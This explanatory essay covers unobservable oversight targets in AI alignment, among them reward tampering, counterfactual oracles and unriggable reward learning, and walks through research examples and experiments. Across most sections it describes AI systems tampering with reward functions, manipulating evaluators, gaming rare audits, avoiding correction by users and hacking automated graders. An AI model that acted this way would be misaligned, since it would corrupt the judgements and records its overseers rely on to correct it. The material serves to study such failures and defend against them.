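# Unobservable oversight targets: protection against tampering or obstacle to validation?

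## What is an oversight target, and when is it unobservable?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of this work relies on comparing what a system does with what some person or group would judge that it should do. The judgement that developers want the system's behaviour to match is the oversight target, and the overseer is the person, group or system whose judgement it is. Usually the overseer looks at what the system did and judges it. But developers can also choose a judgement that nobody will ever make, such as the view people would reach after long deliberation under ideal conditions, and train a system to act on its best estimate of that view. Researchers have proposed such targets since at least 2012. They disagree about whether the missing judgement makes a system safer or just harder to check.

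Suppose a foundation lets an AI system allocate its research grants. The foundation wants each application to get the verdict that a panel of twelve experts would reach after a month studying the proposal, the referees' reports, the budget and the applicants' earlier results. This would take a full person-year of work per application, so the panel never meets. Its verdict is still the target, which means the foundation has specified the process that would produce the right answer, but nobody knows what that answer is.

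### Target, signal and tampering

A system cannot learn from verdicts that do not exist, so the foundation has to train it on something easier to obtain. Suppose programme officers spend an hour on each application and then rate the system's decision out of ten. Those ratings are the training signal, meaning the rewards, labels or ratings that training uses. Let V(x) be the panel's verdict on application x and d(x) the system's decision. The foundation wants d(x) to equal V(x), but training pushes the system towards decisions that earn high ratings.

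A system tracks its target when d(x) agrees with V(x), on new applications as well as on those from training. Validation means collecting evidence, independent of the training signal, about whether the system tracks its target. A high average rating from the programme officers does not count, because training optimised that rating, and any blind spot the officers share would affect it too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly divides the problem into finding a satisfactory definition of human values, gathering data compatible with that definition, and finding learning algorithms that generalise reliably from the data.

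The gap between target and signal has a standard form in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) write the reward that an agent observes at time t as R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ stands for the reward function as currently implemented. The designers intend the reward to be R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* stands for the function they had in mind. An agent that maximises the observed reward does the intended task only while Θₜ stays close enough to Θ*, and the agent's own actions may change Θₜ.

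Their running example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake, and visiting the user's square corrects it. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1 whenever the agent stands on them. An agent that maximizes only observed reward does best by setting both rewards to +1 and then collecting all the rocks and diamonds.

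That is reward tampering, which means influencing the process that produces the reward, or the information that process receives, instead of doing the task. Everitt and colleagues distinguish it from gaming, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation without altering it. For example, the system games the officers' form if it funds applications with long lists of partners because the form gives a point for every partner institution. It is tampering if it edits the stored ratings or keeps a referee's inconvenient report from the officers.

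Evaluator manipulation is reward tampering in which the system influences the overseer's judgement. Suppose the foundation did convene its panel and let the system write the briefing papers. If the system learned to slant them until the twelve members agreed with it, it would be manipulating its evaluator. Everitt and colleagues repeat, without endorsing, the hypothesis that social media algorithms already do something similar by influencing their users' emotions to get more "likes".

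Whether behavior counts as gaming or tampering depends partly on stipulation. In the grid example, a description of the squares alone doesn't identify two of them as part of a reward function. The designers have to add that interpretation, along with the conditions they expect to hold. Likewise, a slanted briefing paper counts as tampering because the foundation assumed that briefing papers would be neutral.

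A target is uninfluenceable if its value does not depend on what the system does. A target can be uninfluenceable without being unobservable, or unobservable without being uninfluenceable. If the panel reached a verdict last year and locked it in a safe, the system cannot change it, but the foundation can read it whenever it likes. A verdict that nobody will ever reach is unobservable but can still depend on the system, for example if the imagined panel would be reading documents that the system wrote.

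### Secret, sampled and never realised

Developers can hide a target from a system in ways that leave very different amounts of information in their own hands.

The mildest case is a secret test. Suppose the panel did meet once to judge two hundred old applications, and the foundation kept the verdicts out of the training data. The verdicts are then hidden only from the system, so the foundation can run it on those applications and count how often d(x) matches V(x).

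Or the foundation could convene the panel for one application in a hundred, chosen at random after the system has made its decision. Obtaining the overseer's judgement on a case in this way is called an audit. For the other ninety-nine applications the target is counterfactual, meaning that it is what the panel would have concluded under conditions that did not occur, in this case if the application had been chosen. As long as the system cannot predict which applications will be chosen, the audited cases let the foundation estimate how well the system's decisions match the panel's judgement on the rest.

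A never-realised target is never audited. The panel does not meet for any application, so the developers have no more information about its verdicts than the system has. Only a target like this, whose value nobody ever records, is unobservable in the strict sense.

The dispute is sharpest over never-realised targets because the other arrangements are compromises between validation and protection against tampering. A secret test provides validation, and random audits provide some. But both require people to make an actual judgement and store a record of it, and a capable system might try to influence those people or tamper with the record. When the foundation cancels its last audit, it removes the last such judgement, but it also loses its last chance to compare d(x) with V(x) directly.

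### Where never-realised targets come from

The idea arose because nobody can list everything that people value in a form a machine could follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed an alternative called "indirect normativity". The EA Forum's reference entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

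The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to make this exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He presented what was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without caveats. He did not claim that it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay, outlines the construction. It starts with a mathematical model of a single human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The goal is whatever utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome) the brain comes up with. The essay compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is a complete definition even though n is hard to compute. A system with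 this goal would not need to run the centuries of reflection, only to reason about how they would probably turn out.

The same essay objects that every modelling choice is implicitly an ethical choice. Perhaps the model should leave out hunger because hungry people are less charitable, or keep it because the capacity to go hungry may be part of what grounds human empathy. This is an objection to the target as a guide to what is good. Whether a trained system tracks the target is a separate question, since a foundation could pick the ideal panel and still end up with a system that ignores it.

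In *Approval directed agents*, a later essay on the explanatory website Arbital, Christiano called his 2012 construction a "truly outlandish process of reflection" and proposed a more modest version. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh would think for a few hours rather than centuries, partly because very long reflection might change his priorities or persuade him that he lives in a simulation, and partly because a few hours of thought are much easier to predict. Hugh does not have to rate anything, because the ratings come from a "hypothetical rating process", so he can oversee many agents at once. The hypothetical Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight, without anyone having to provide them.

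HCH, which Christiano described in 2016, is a different idealisation. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person, Hugh, receives a question and may put further questions to a machine, which answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting copies of himself, who consult more copies, without limit. If three lemmas would settle a mathematical conjecture, he might hand each one to a copy, and a copy that found its lemma too hard would split it again. Nobody can run an unlimited tree of people, but the idea can still guide the design of training methods, as the researcher Beth Barnes explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who has the model's help, uses an implicit tree of questions and sub-questions much like HCH. In debate, two models argue, and their argument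 follows a single path down such a tree until it reaches something a human can check.

A target of this recursive kind may not have one definite value. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, J is a function that answers questions, and R(J) is the function that gives a person's answers after a few days' work on each question with J available to consult. J counts as the person's considered judgement if J = R(J), so that further reflection changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such a J exists, possibly a randomised one, but not that it is unique. Christiano's worst case is an answer that makes anyone who reads it repeat it as their own answer to whatever question they are working on. A J that always gave this answer would also be a fixed point, though he thinks so extreme an outcome unlikely.

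The essay also proposes an implementation in which a program asks the person for help with 1% of its questions and predicts the person's answers to the other 99%. The recorded answers are samples of what the person says with imperfect help, because the person consults the current predictor while answering, and the predictor makes mistakes. They match the ideal only to the extent that the predictor is already good, so the ideal target is not itself sampled, though it looks that way.

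Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes the step from rare consultation to none at all. Each time a system needs feedback, it flips a heavily biased coin. If the coin comes up heads, which has a probability of 0.001% in Christiano's example, the system consults a human, who can take far longer over the answer than the system took over the decision. Otherwise it consults nobody. In both cases it acts on a prediction of what the human would say if the coin came up heads. At that rate, a million decisions lead to about ten consultations. Because there is so much time to deliberate, the human can also be a group, such as a panel of twelve or, in Christiano's extreme case, an entire democracy.

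Christiano has the system sometimes consult the overseer so that the predictor has a concrete experiment to predict. There are two reasons to keep the probability of consultation above zero. An overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten the job, and the predictor needs some data. A good predictor might need little, since someone who asks for care with a set of boxes will presumably object to a plan that drops them. If the predictor could handle more extreme counterfactuals, Christiano continues, there might be no need for a human at all, and the instruction could be "Predict what Bob would say, if we had trained him to oversee you." He remarks that this changes little in the details, and for the rest of the essay he conservatively assumes that the consultations do take place. But it matters a lot for anyone who wants to check the system, because nobody trains Bob, so he never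 supplies any answers to compare with the predictions.

### The two claims

Supporters of never-realised targets hold that these targets remove what a system could corrupt. A system that maximises a rating can raise it by influencing the rater. If the system instead takes the action it expects the overseer would have approved, and the overseer never rules, there is no rater to influence. Nothing the system does now can change what twelve people would have concluded after a month that never takes place. Christiano makes a similar claim even for a version in which Hugh may enter some ratings later. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its reward signal, would have reason to interfere with those ratings, whereas Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". Everitt and colleagues likewise observe that an agent that directly optimises the intended reward function is, by definition,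 unable to tamper with that function.

Critics hold that the same absence prevents developers from finding out what they have built. The foundation trains on its officers' ratings and hopes for a system that follows the panel. A system that has learned to please programme officers could earn the same ratings throughout training as one that has learned to follow the panel, yet the two could decide differently on the first unusual application. Christiano also worries that agents selected by their behaviour alone may maximise reported approval in test cases but not in general, just as humans do not reliably maximise their reproductive fitness. He adds that agents built around explicit goals have the same problem. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to outer alignment, the question of whether the training process aims at the right thing, and set aside whether the trained model takes on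 that aim. On the critics' view, proving that no system can tamper with V(x) does not show how the foundation's system arrives at d(x).

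## Why would a target that is never observed be hard to tamper with?

However capable a system is, it gains by tampering with something only if its actions can change that thing and the change then raises its reward. To check the supporters' claim that a target that is never observed is hard to tamper with, we therefore need to trace how a system's actions could affect its reward.

### Causal influence diagrams

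A causal influence diagram shows these links in a decision problem. Each variable is a node, and the arrows between nodes never form a loop. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities whose sum it maximises, and round nodes are everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may affect Y. A dotted arrow from X to a decision means that the agent knows X when it decides. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, which can use only what the agent knows at the time.

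*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, because people like some posts more than others. It also affects the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on next. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system might get more clicks by choosing posts that stir up strong feelings. The designers want it to earn clicks by finding posts that suit the user as she is, but the diagram also contains a path from the choice of posts through her opinions to the reward.

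Let U be the total utility of an agent that follows an optimal policy, and let U(X_d) be the utility that would result if X took the value it has under an alternative decision d, and d affected the world only through X. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from that of U, given what the agent has observed.

A diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X, so X_d equals X, or X cannot affect the utility. In both cases U(X_d) equals U, so there is no incentive. Conversely, *Agent Incentives* shows how to fill in the numbers of any diagram with such a path so that the incentive arises.

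A path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, since an arrow can stand for a very weak effect or for none. Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to reward tampering over many time steps. They use diagrams only to prove that an agent lacks an instrumental goal, meaning a goal it has because reaching it brings more reward.

An agent can also change something it has no incentive to change. Every optimal policy might change X as a side effect, and the definition doesn't cover such side effects. For example, a recommender with no incentive to influence opinions could still influence them by accident. The result also depends on the designers drawing the right diagram. If they leave out an arrow, the proof is still valid for the diagram, but the diagram doesn't describe the actual problem.

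Another rule applies when every path from X to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions. The agent can then gain from influencing X only by making X more informative about something else. In the fitness tracker example from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), the incentives to intervene on the step count and the tracker's firmware are for information, while the incentive to intervene on physical activity is for direct control.

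### What three agents do with rocks and diamonds

In the grid from the previous section, the agent's observed reward at each step is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers intend Θ_diamond to be +1 and Θ_rock to be −1, so the intended reward for one diamond and one rock in the goal area is 0. But an agent that has set both parameters to +1 observes a reward of 2 for the same arrangement.

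In the diagram, the agent's action A₁ can affect the reward R₂ through the next state S₂, the path the designers want the agent to use. But A₁ can also affect R₂ through the reward parameters Θ₂. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function (Claim 1). In this grid, the optimal standard agent does tamper with it.

A direct-learning agent has a different objective. It maximises the intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ*). The agent can't see Θ*, and it treats whatever the user tells it as data Dₜ about Θ*. No arrow runs from the agent's actions to Θ*, but the agent can still affect the data, for instance by avoiding the user, and what it could gain by that depends on three assumptions:

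- The data are private to the agent, which means that they affect the world only through what the agent does.
- The data are uninformative about how the world changes, because Θ* has no direct effect on states.
- The rewards depend on states and on Θ*, but not on the data.

Together, the privacy and reward assumptions guarantee that every path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's own actions. By the information rule, the agent can then gain only by making the data more informative. If the data carry no information about how the world changes, they can be informative only about Θ*. It follows that the only instrumental goal a direct-learning agent can have for the data is to make them more informative of the intended reward function (Claim 4).

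In the grid, a direct-learning agent that knows the user's correction is trustworthy walks to the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds. If the designers added an untrustworthy source of corrections, the agent would not change its estimate of Θ* in response to that source.

A counterfactual-reward agent uses the reward function that would have been in place if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, which Everitt and colleagues call π^safe. Its diagram is a "twin network" with two copies of most variables, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under π^safe. The reward depends on the actual states and the hypothetical reward function. The agent's actions affect only the actual copy, so it gains nothing by stepping on the squares that switch the parameters.

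Claim 5 is that the only instrumental goal this agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. Here too, the reward function must be private and uninformative about how the world changes. It must also be state-based, meaning that the reward at each step depends on the state of the world and not on the reward parameters at that step. For example, if π^safe is to go to the user and stay there, an agent that has already learned how the user makes corrections can work out that following π^safe would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

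The assumptions can fail in realistic ways. If other people or systems can see the agent's reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the reward function carries information about the world, an agent that plans for later changes to it might modify it just to learn from the user's reaction. Even when all the assumptions hold, the goal of making the data more informative can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about what they want. Direct learning also requires the designers to specify how the data relate to Θ*, since the agent cannot learn this from the data.

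Both claims cover tampering with the standard of judgement, but not with the evidence it is applied to. In the foundation example, a system that cannot change the panel's standards might still doctor the application file. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and certain squares add a fake diamond to its view. A standard agent does best by filling its view with fake diamonds and going to the goal area. To address this, Everitt and colleagues consider basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observations. Such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model if the model is private, the reward function is fixed and the agent plans as if the model would not change. But the reward function has to be able to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

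### An oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can still affect the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the system, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the prediction gets the highest score.

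*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it, and release would give it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer.

Their alternative is the counterfactual oracle. The oracle is asked for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time, and it gives an answer o. Then, with some small probability, there is an erasure event E. If E happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for F to become known and scores the answer against it. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

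R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't.

S is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. A familiar example is the squared-error rule, −(F − o)². If F has mean m, the expected value of (F − o)² is the variance of F plus (m − o)². The variance doesn't depend on the answer, so the best answer is o = m. More generally, any strictly convex differentiable function g gives a proper scoring rule g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). With g(o) = o², this is 2oF − o², which equals the squared-error rule plus F².

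All this assumes that F stays the same whatever the oracle answers, and once people read the answer that may be false. The erasure event restores the assumption. The oracle's expected reward for answering o is

P(E) × E(S(F, o) | E, o).

A random draw fixes P(E), so the answer o does not affect it. If E happens, nobody reads o, so o cannot affect F, and E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every answer. The oracle therefore does best with o = E(F | E), the value it would expect F to have if nobody saw the answer. An answer that tricks its readers into releasing the oracle works only if somebody reads it, and by then the reward is already fixed at 0.

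The argument requires an automated scorer that the oracle cannot manipulate, as Armstrong and O'Rourke state. The argument also limits which questions can be asked. They point out that asking whether a medical treatment works will produce useful answers only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure event occurs.

A test of the design used 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If the oracle announces a forecast, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast.

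If the oracle announces 6 for the company that would have made 6, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, and the forecast is wrong. An announced forecast p comes true only if p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. A predictor rewarded for announced forecasts under the squared-error rule would do best to announce 10.5, which would raise the profit by 4.5. Under the rule 2oF − o², it would do even better by exaggerating, because the expected score becomes 8.4o + 0.2o² and keeps rising with the forecast. The two rules are equivalent only if the forecast cannot affect the profit.

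The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke used a basic neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which received the company's identity as input and learned only from erasure events. As the number of those events grew, the mean squared error went to zero on unread forecasts but not on announced ones, because the oracle was predicting what profits would be if nobody heard its prediction. For a company with base profit b, a fully trained oracle's announced forecast is too low by 0.3b. If all 26 companies come up equally often, that gives a mean squared error of about 19.

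The experiment illustrates the algebra more than it tests it. The network had no opportunity to manipulate anything, because it could only output a number and its training data contained only the profits of companies whose forecasts nobody had read. But the two curves clearly show that the design gives the wrong number to anyone who wants to know what profit a company will make once its forecast is public.

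The foundation could use the same design by letting F be the panel's verdict. For one application in a thousand, chosen at random, the panel would judge the case without seeing the system's recommendation. The system would earn reward only on those applications, so its best policy would be to predict the verdict the panel reaches without reading the recommendation. Making a recommendation more persuasive would not increase the reward, because the panel never sees the recommendations that are rewarded.

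This target is sometimes realised, since the panel meets for one application in a thousand and the foundation keeps its verdicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that comes closer to a target that is never realised. Its erasure events happen only in the "planning world", a deliberately inaccurate model of the real world that the agent uses to work out what to answer. The agent still answers as if nobody would read its answer, but no real answer has to be hidden. The agent has the same reason not to manipulate readers in both designs, but only the version with real erasure events also gives its developers a set of scored cases.

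### Uninfluenceable and unriggable

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define in general terms the property these designs aim for. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while already acting on it. A learning process is a rule that gives P(R | h), the probability that R is the correct reward function after a complete history h of actions and observations.

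The process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to finding out a fact about the environment. Formally, there must be a probability P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about which environment it is in, but the correct reward function depends only on the environment.

A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process meets this condition, but so do some processes that the agent can influence.

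Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the parents are sure to agree but the child doesn't know which career they will name, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

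Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable, because no fact about the environment determines which career is correct. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking correct and asking the father makes medicine correct.

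An agent can still manipulate a process that is unriggable. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that reverses the goal, so that it earns reward if its side loses. Whether or not it does this, the chance that it ends up with a reward for a white victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still does best to reverse the goal, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

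Ryan Carey, one of the researchers behind *Agent Incentives*, suggested a comparison with medical statistics in a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. Uninfluenceability is like requiring that a treatment has no effect on any patient, whereas unriggability is like requiring only that its average effect is zero, which allows large effects that cancel out.

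Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid version of the parents example, with a cost of 0.1 per step. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent learned to ask neither. Until it asked, its reward function stayed an even mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions, so it went straight for the banker's money. This gave it a nominal reward of 4.9, but −0.1 under the correct reward function. In the unriggable case, it learned to ask the father, who stood closer. Its nominal reward was 5.2, but it earned 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer, which Armstrong and colleagues stipulate is the correct one. An agent that used the mother's answer throughout earned 5.0.

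That last agent came from a construction that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy and define the correct reward function as the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the correct reward function is whatever she would say, whether or not the agent ever goes to her.

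Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, had earlier called this idea a "policy counterfactual". In their example, a robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serve drinks to people with wristbands. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. It loses a point for a wrong decision at the door only if a human checks that visitor's ID, which happens 1% of the time, so the robot gives everybody a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to reward drinks according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked IDs. The robot can't change that by handing out wristbands, and it now does best by giving wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. It never has to carry out this default policy, which performs poorly, with an average reward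 of −1.

The remedy also limits the people in charge. If staff removed a visitor's wristband as a signal to stop serving him, the robot would have no reason to obey, since its reward depends on a hypothetical ID check. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that the policy counterfactual is not useful when people want the event itself to give them actual control over the agent. Armstrong and colleagues argue more generally that a learning process humans can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get a great deal right in advance.

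### Independence from the system, with or without a record

None of these arguments assumes that the target is unobservable, as Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with an envelope. Suppose developers tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. This target is uninfluenceable, provided the agent follows the instruction, yet anyone can open the envelope and read the reward. If they tell the agent to maximise the reward that will be written there in an hour, it can write its own. If they tell it to maximise the reward that would have been written there in an hour had they never turned it on, the target is again uninfluenceable, but nobody can read it. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

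The instruction about the past and the instruction about what would have been written protect equally well against tampering, although developers can read only the first. The agent acts too late to affect the answer in the first case, and in the second it acts in a different world from the one that determines the answer.

The path rule leads to the same result. To let developers read a target V, one adds an arrow from V to a record of V. Because this arrow leads out of V, it cannot create a path from the system's decision to V. The danger comes from also making the system's reward depend on the record. If the system can alter the record, there is then a path from its decision through the record to its reward. Developers can prevent this by never recording V, but they could also keep the record and leave it out of the reward. They would still have to be careful about how they used it. If they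 retrained the system whenever the record showed a mismatch, a system that took its later rewards into account might have a reason to tamper with the record.

Everitt and colleagues prove their strongest claim about the reward function for an agent whose reward function developers can read. The agent evaluates each plan with its current reward function, even if that function may later change. One version takes into account that a changed function would change its own behaviour, so it has an incentive to preserve the current one. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks. The other version plans as if the current function would guide all its later actions. According to Claim 3, this version has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, provided the function is private and state-based. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, so its mistaken reward function gets corrected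 and it collects diamonds. Claims 4 and 5 are weaker because they allow goals about gathering information.

Under Claim 3, protection doesn't depend on secrecy at all. The agent's current reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, which developers can inspect whenever they like, though it isn't necessarily the function they intended and improves only if the user corrects it. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to keep a sensitive variable off the path to the reward. One is to evaluate future situations using the variable's current value. The other is to use a latent variable, which nobody directly observes, outside the agent's influence. They add that latent variables are harder to specify and take more computation to optimise.

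Ordinary supervised learning is a more familiar case. An image classifier trains on labels that people produced without seeing its answers, so its answers have no effect on those labels. The developers have all the labels on file. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues use the same diagram for this arrangement and for Christiano's "act-based" agents.

An unobservable target can still be open to manipulation, as in the case of the recommender. *Agent Incentives* proposes to repair the recommender by rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, instead of real clicks. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked on with her original opinions. If its predictions include the effect of earlier posts on her, the recommender can again increase its reward by changing her opinions. For example, the target might be whether the user, with the opinions she has after a month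 of recommendations, would click on a post she never sees. Nobody will record that click, but the recommender has had a month to influence the opinions it depends on.

The four combinations look like this:

| | The system's actions cannot affect the target | The system's actions can affect the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody records the target** | The reward written in the envelope an hour ago | The reward that will be written in the envelope in an hour |
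| **Nobody ever records the target** | The reward that would have been written if nobody had turned the system on | Whether a user whose opinions the system has shaped would click on a post she never sees |

The formal results offer protection in the left-hand column, which includes targets of both kinds. For the foundation, this means that the panel's verdicts are protected from the system's influence if the panel works from material the system had no part in producing and reaches its verdict without seeing the system's recommendation. A panel that met under those conditions would be just as hard to manipulate as one that never met, and the foundation could compare its verdicts with the system's decisions. The case for not holding the meeting has to rest on something else, such as the person-year of work each application would require, or doubt that the foundation could keep the system away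 from the panel and its records.

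## Where does that protection break down?

The formal results describe an agent that maximises exactly the objective its designers wrote down. The foundation would instead have a neural network, and would know for certain only that a training algorithm adjusted the network until its decisions scored well.

### What the trained network is after

The proofs by Everitt and colleagues cover outer alignment, not what a trained model ends up pursuing. A network could therefore train on an objective it cannot influence and still learn a different one that leads it to tamper.

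In an early exchange about this on the AI Alignment Forum, Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restated the counterfactual oracle in machine learning terms. In an erasure event, a process that never sees the oracle's answer supplies a label. An automated grader measures the distance between the answer and the label, and training reduces that distance, called the loss. Dai originally wrote that a grader this simple would rule out reward hacking.

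Alex Turner objected in the comments that the grader is a physical system that the oracle's output can affect. In his view, even if the grader is very hard to hack, users are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. Paul Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, doesn't optimise for hacking. It computes how a small change to each weight would change the loss, holding the label and the distance formula fixed, so it never favours a change for helping the network affect the grader. But Christiano conceded that if a network somehow hacked its way to zero loss, training would stop correcting it.

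Wei Dai then pointed out that different kinds of network would behave identically in every training episode where no hacking occurs. One kind tries to bring its answer close to the label. Another tries to make the grader report a small distance, and would hack the grader if it got the chance. Dai initially thought developers should want the first kind, but then noticed that it could match the label by changing it. Developers need a network that tries to match the label while ignoring any influence it has over the label, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

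*Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers oracles that learn from historical data. Several policies can minimise the loss on such data and then behave differently on new questions. For example, one oracle may predict what will happen in the real world, and another what would happen in a counterfactual world. Historical data cannot distinguish them if nobody read the oracle's forecasts at the time.

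Erasure events can reveal whether an oracle gives self-fulfilling forecasts. The company in the earlier experiment makes a profit of 6 if nobody hears a forecast, and 10.5 if the oracle announces 10.5. An oracle that always announced 10.5 would be wrong by 4.5 whenever an erasure event hid its answer, and training would correct it. But erasure events cannot distinguish a network that aims to match the label from one that aims to control the grader, unless one of them attempts to tamper and somebody notices.

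None of this shows that a trained network would tamper, and Christiano has a good argument that ordinary training doesn't push towards it. But supporters wanted a guarantee that holds however capable the system becomes. To get that for a trained network, they would need evidence about its objective that doesn't come from its behaviour in training, such as evidence from inspecting its internal workings.

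### The predictor takes the panel's place

Since the panel leaves no verdicts to train on, the foundation needs a predictor, a learned model whose output V̂(x) estimates what the panel would have judged. The system earns reward when its decision d(x) agrees with V̂(x), whatever V(x) would have been. Software computes V̂(x) from existing files, so the system's actions may be able to affect V̂(x) even though they can't affect V(x).

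Suppose the predictor learns from the programme officers' one-hour ratings, and the foundation retrains it every year. The system could then influence its own reward in several places:

- The predictor reads the referees' reports, the budget and perhaps a summary. If the system writes the summary or picks the referees, it affects what the predictor sees.
- The officers read the system's reasons before they rate its decisions. Persuasive reasons earn higher ratings, and next year's predictor learns from them. This is evaluator manipulation, although the evaluators are the officers and not the panel.
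- Applicants notice what gets funded and write their next proposals accordingly.
- Only funded projects produce results, so the system's decisions determine which successes and failures are available as training data.
- The stored ratings, the predictor's weights and the log of its scores are all on computers, and a system with enough access could alter them.

The foundation can close most of these routes by training the predictor once, on ratings that the officers gave before the system existed, then freezing it and showing it only original documents. But then the protection comes from freezing the predictor and controlling access to it, and the foundation could protect a set of recorded verdicts in the same way. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. A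 frozen predictor also doesn't prevent gaming. Without altering anything, the system can still look for applications that the predictor overrates.

Supporters can reply that the system could be a direct-learning agent, which maximises the intended reward and uses ratings only as evidence about it. Such an agent gains nothing from a rating that it knows to be corrupt, but it needs a way to recognise corruption. For this, the designers have to supply a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each rating under each possible verdict. One suggestion is to assume that users pursue the intended task roughly rationally, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't describe feedback that the agent has tampered with.

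For example, suppose the agent initially gives an application a 50% chance of being approved by the panel. The designers assume that officers give high ratings to 80% of the applications the panel would approve and 20% of those it would reject, so a high rating raises the probability of approval to 80%. Now suppose the officers have read a slanted summary that leads them to give high ratings to 80% of the applications in each group. A high rating then provides no information about the panel's decision, and the probability should stay at 50%, but the designers' formula still gives 80%.

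A counterfactual-reward agent avoids this problem by using the reward function that would have been in place under a harmless policy. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent can estimate that function if the mechanisms behind it are learnable and work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The foundation can learn how its officers correct a system, because they do this all year, but it has no examples of a panel reaching a verdict after a month's work.

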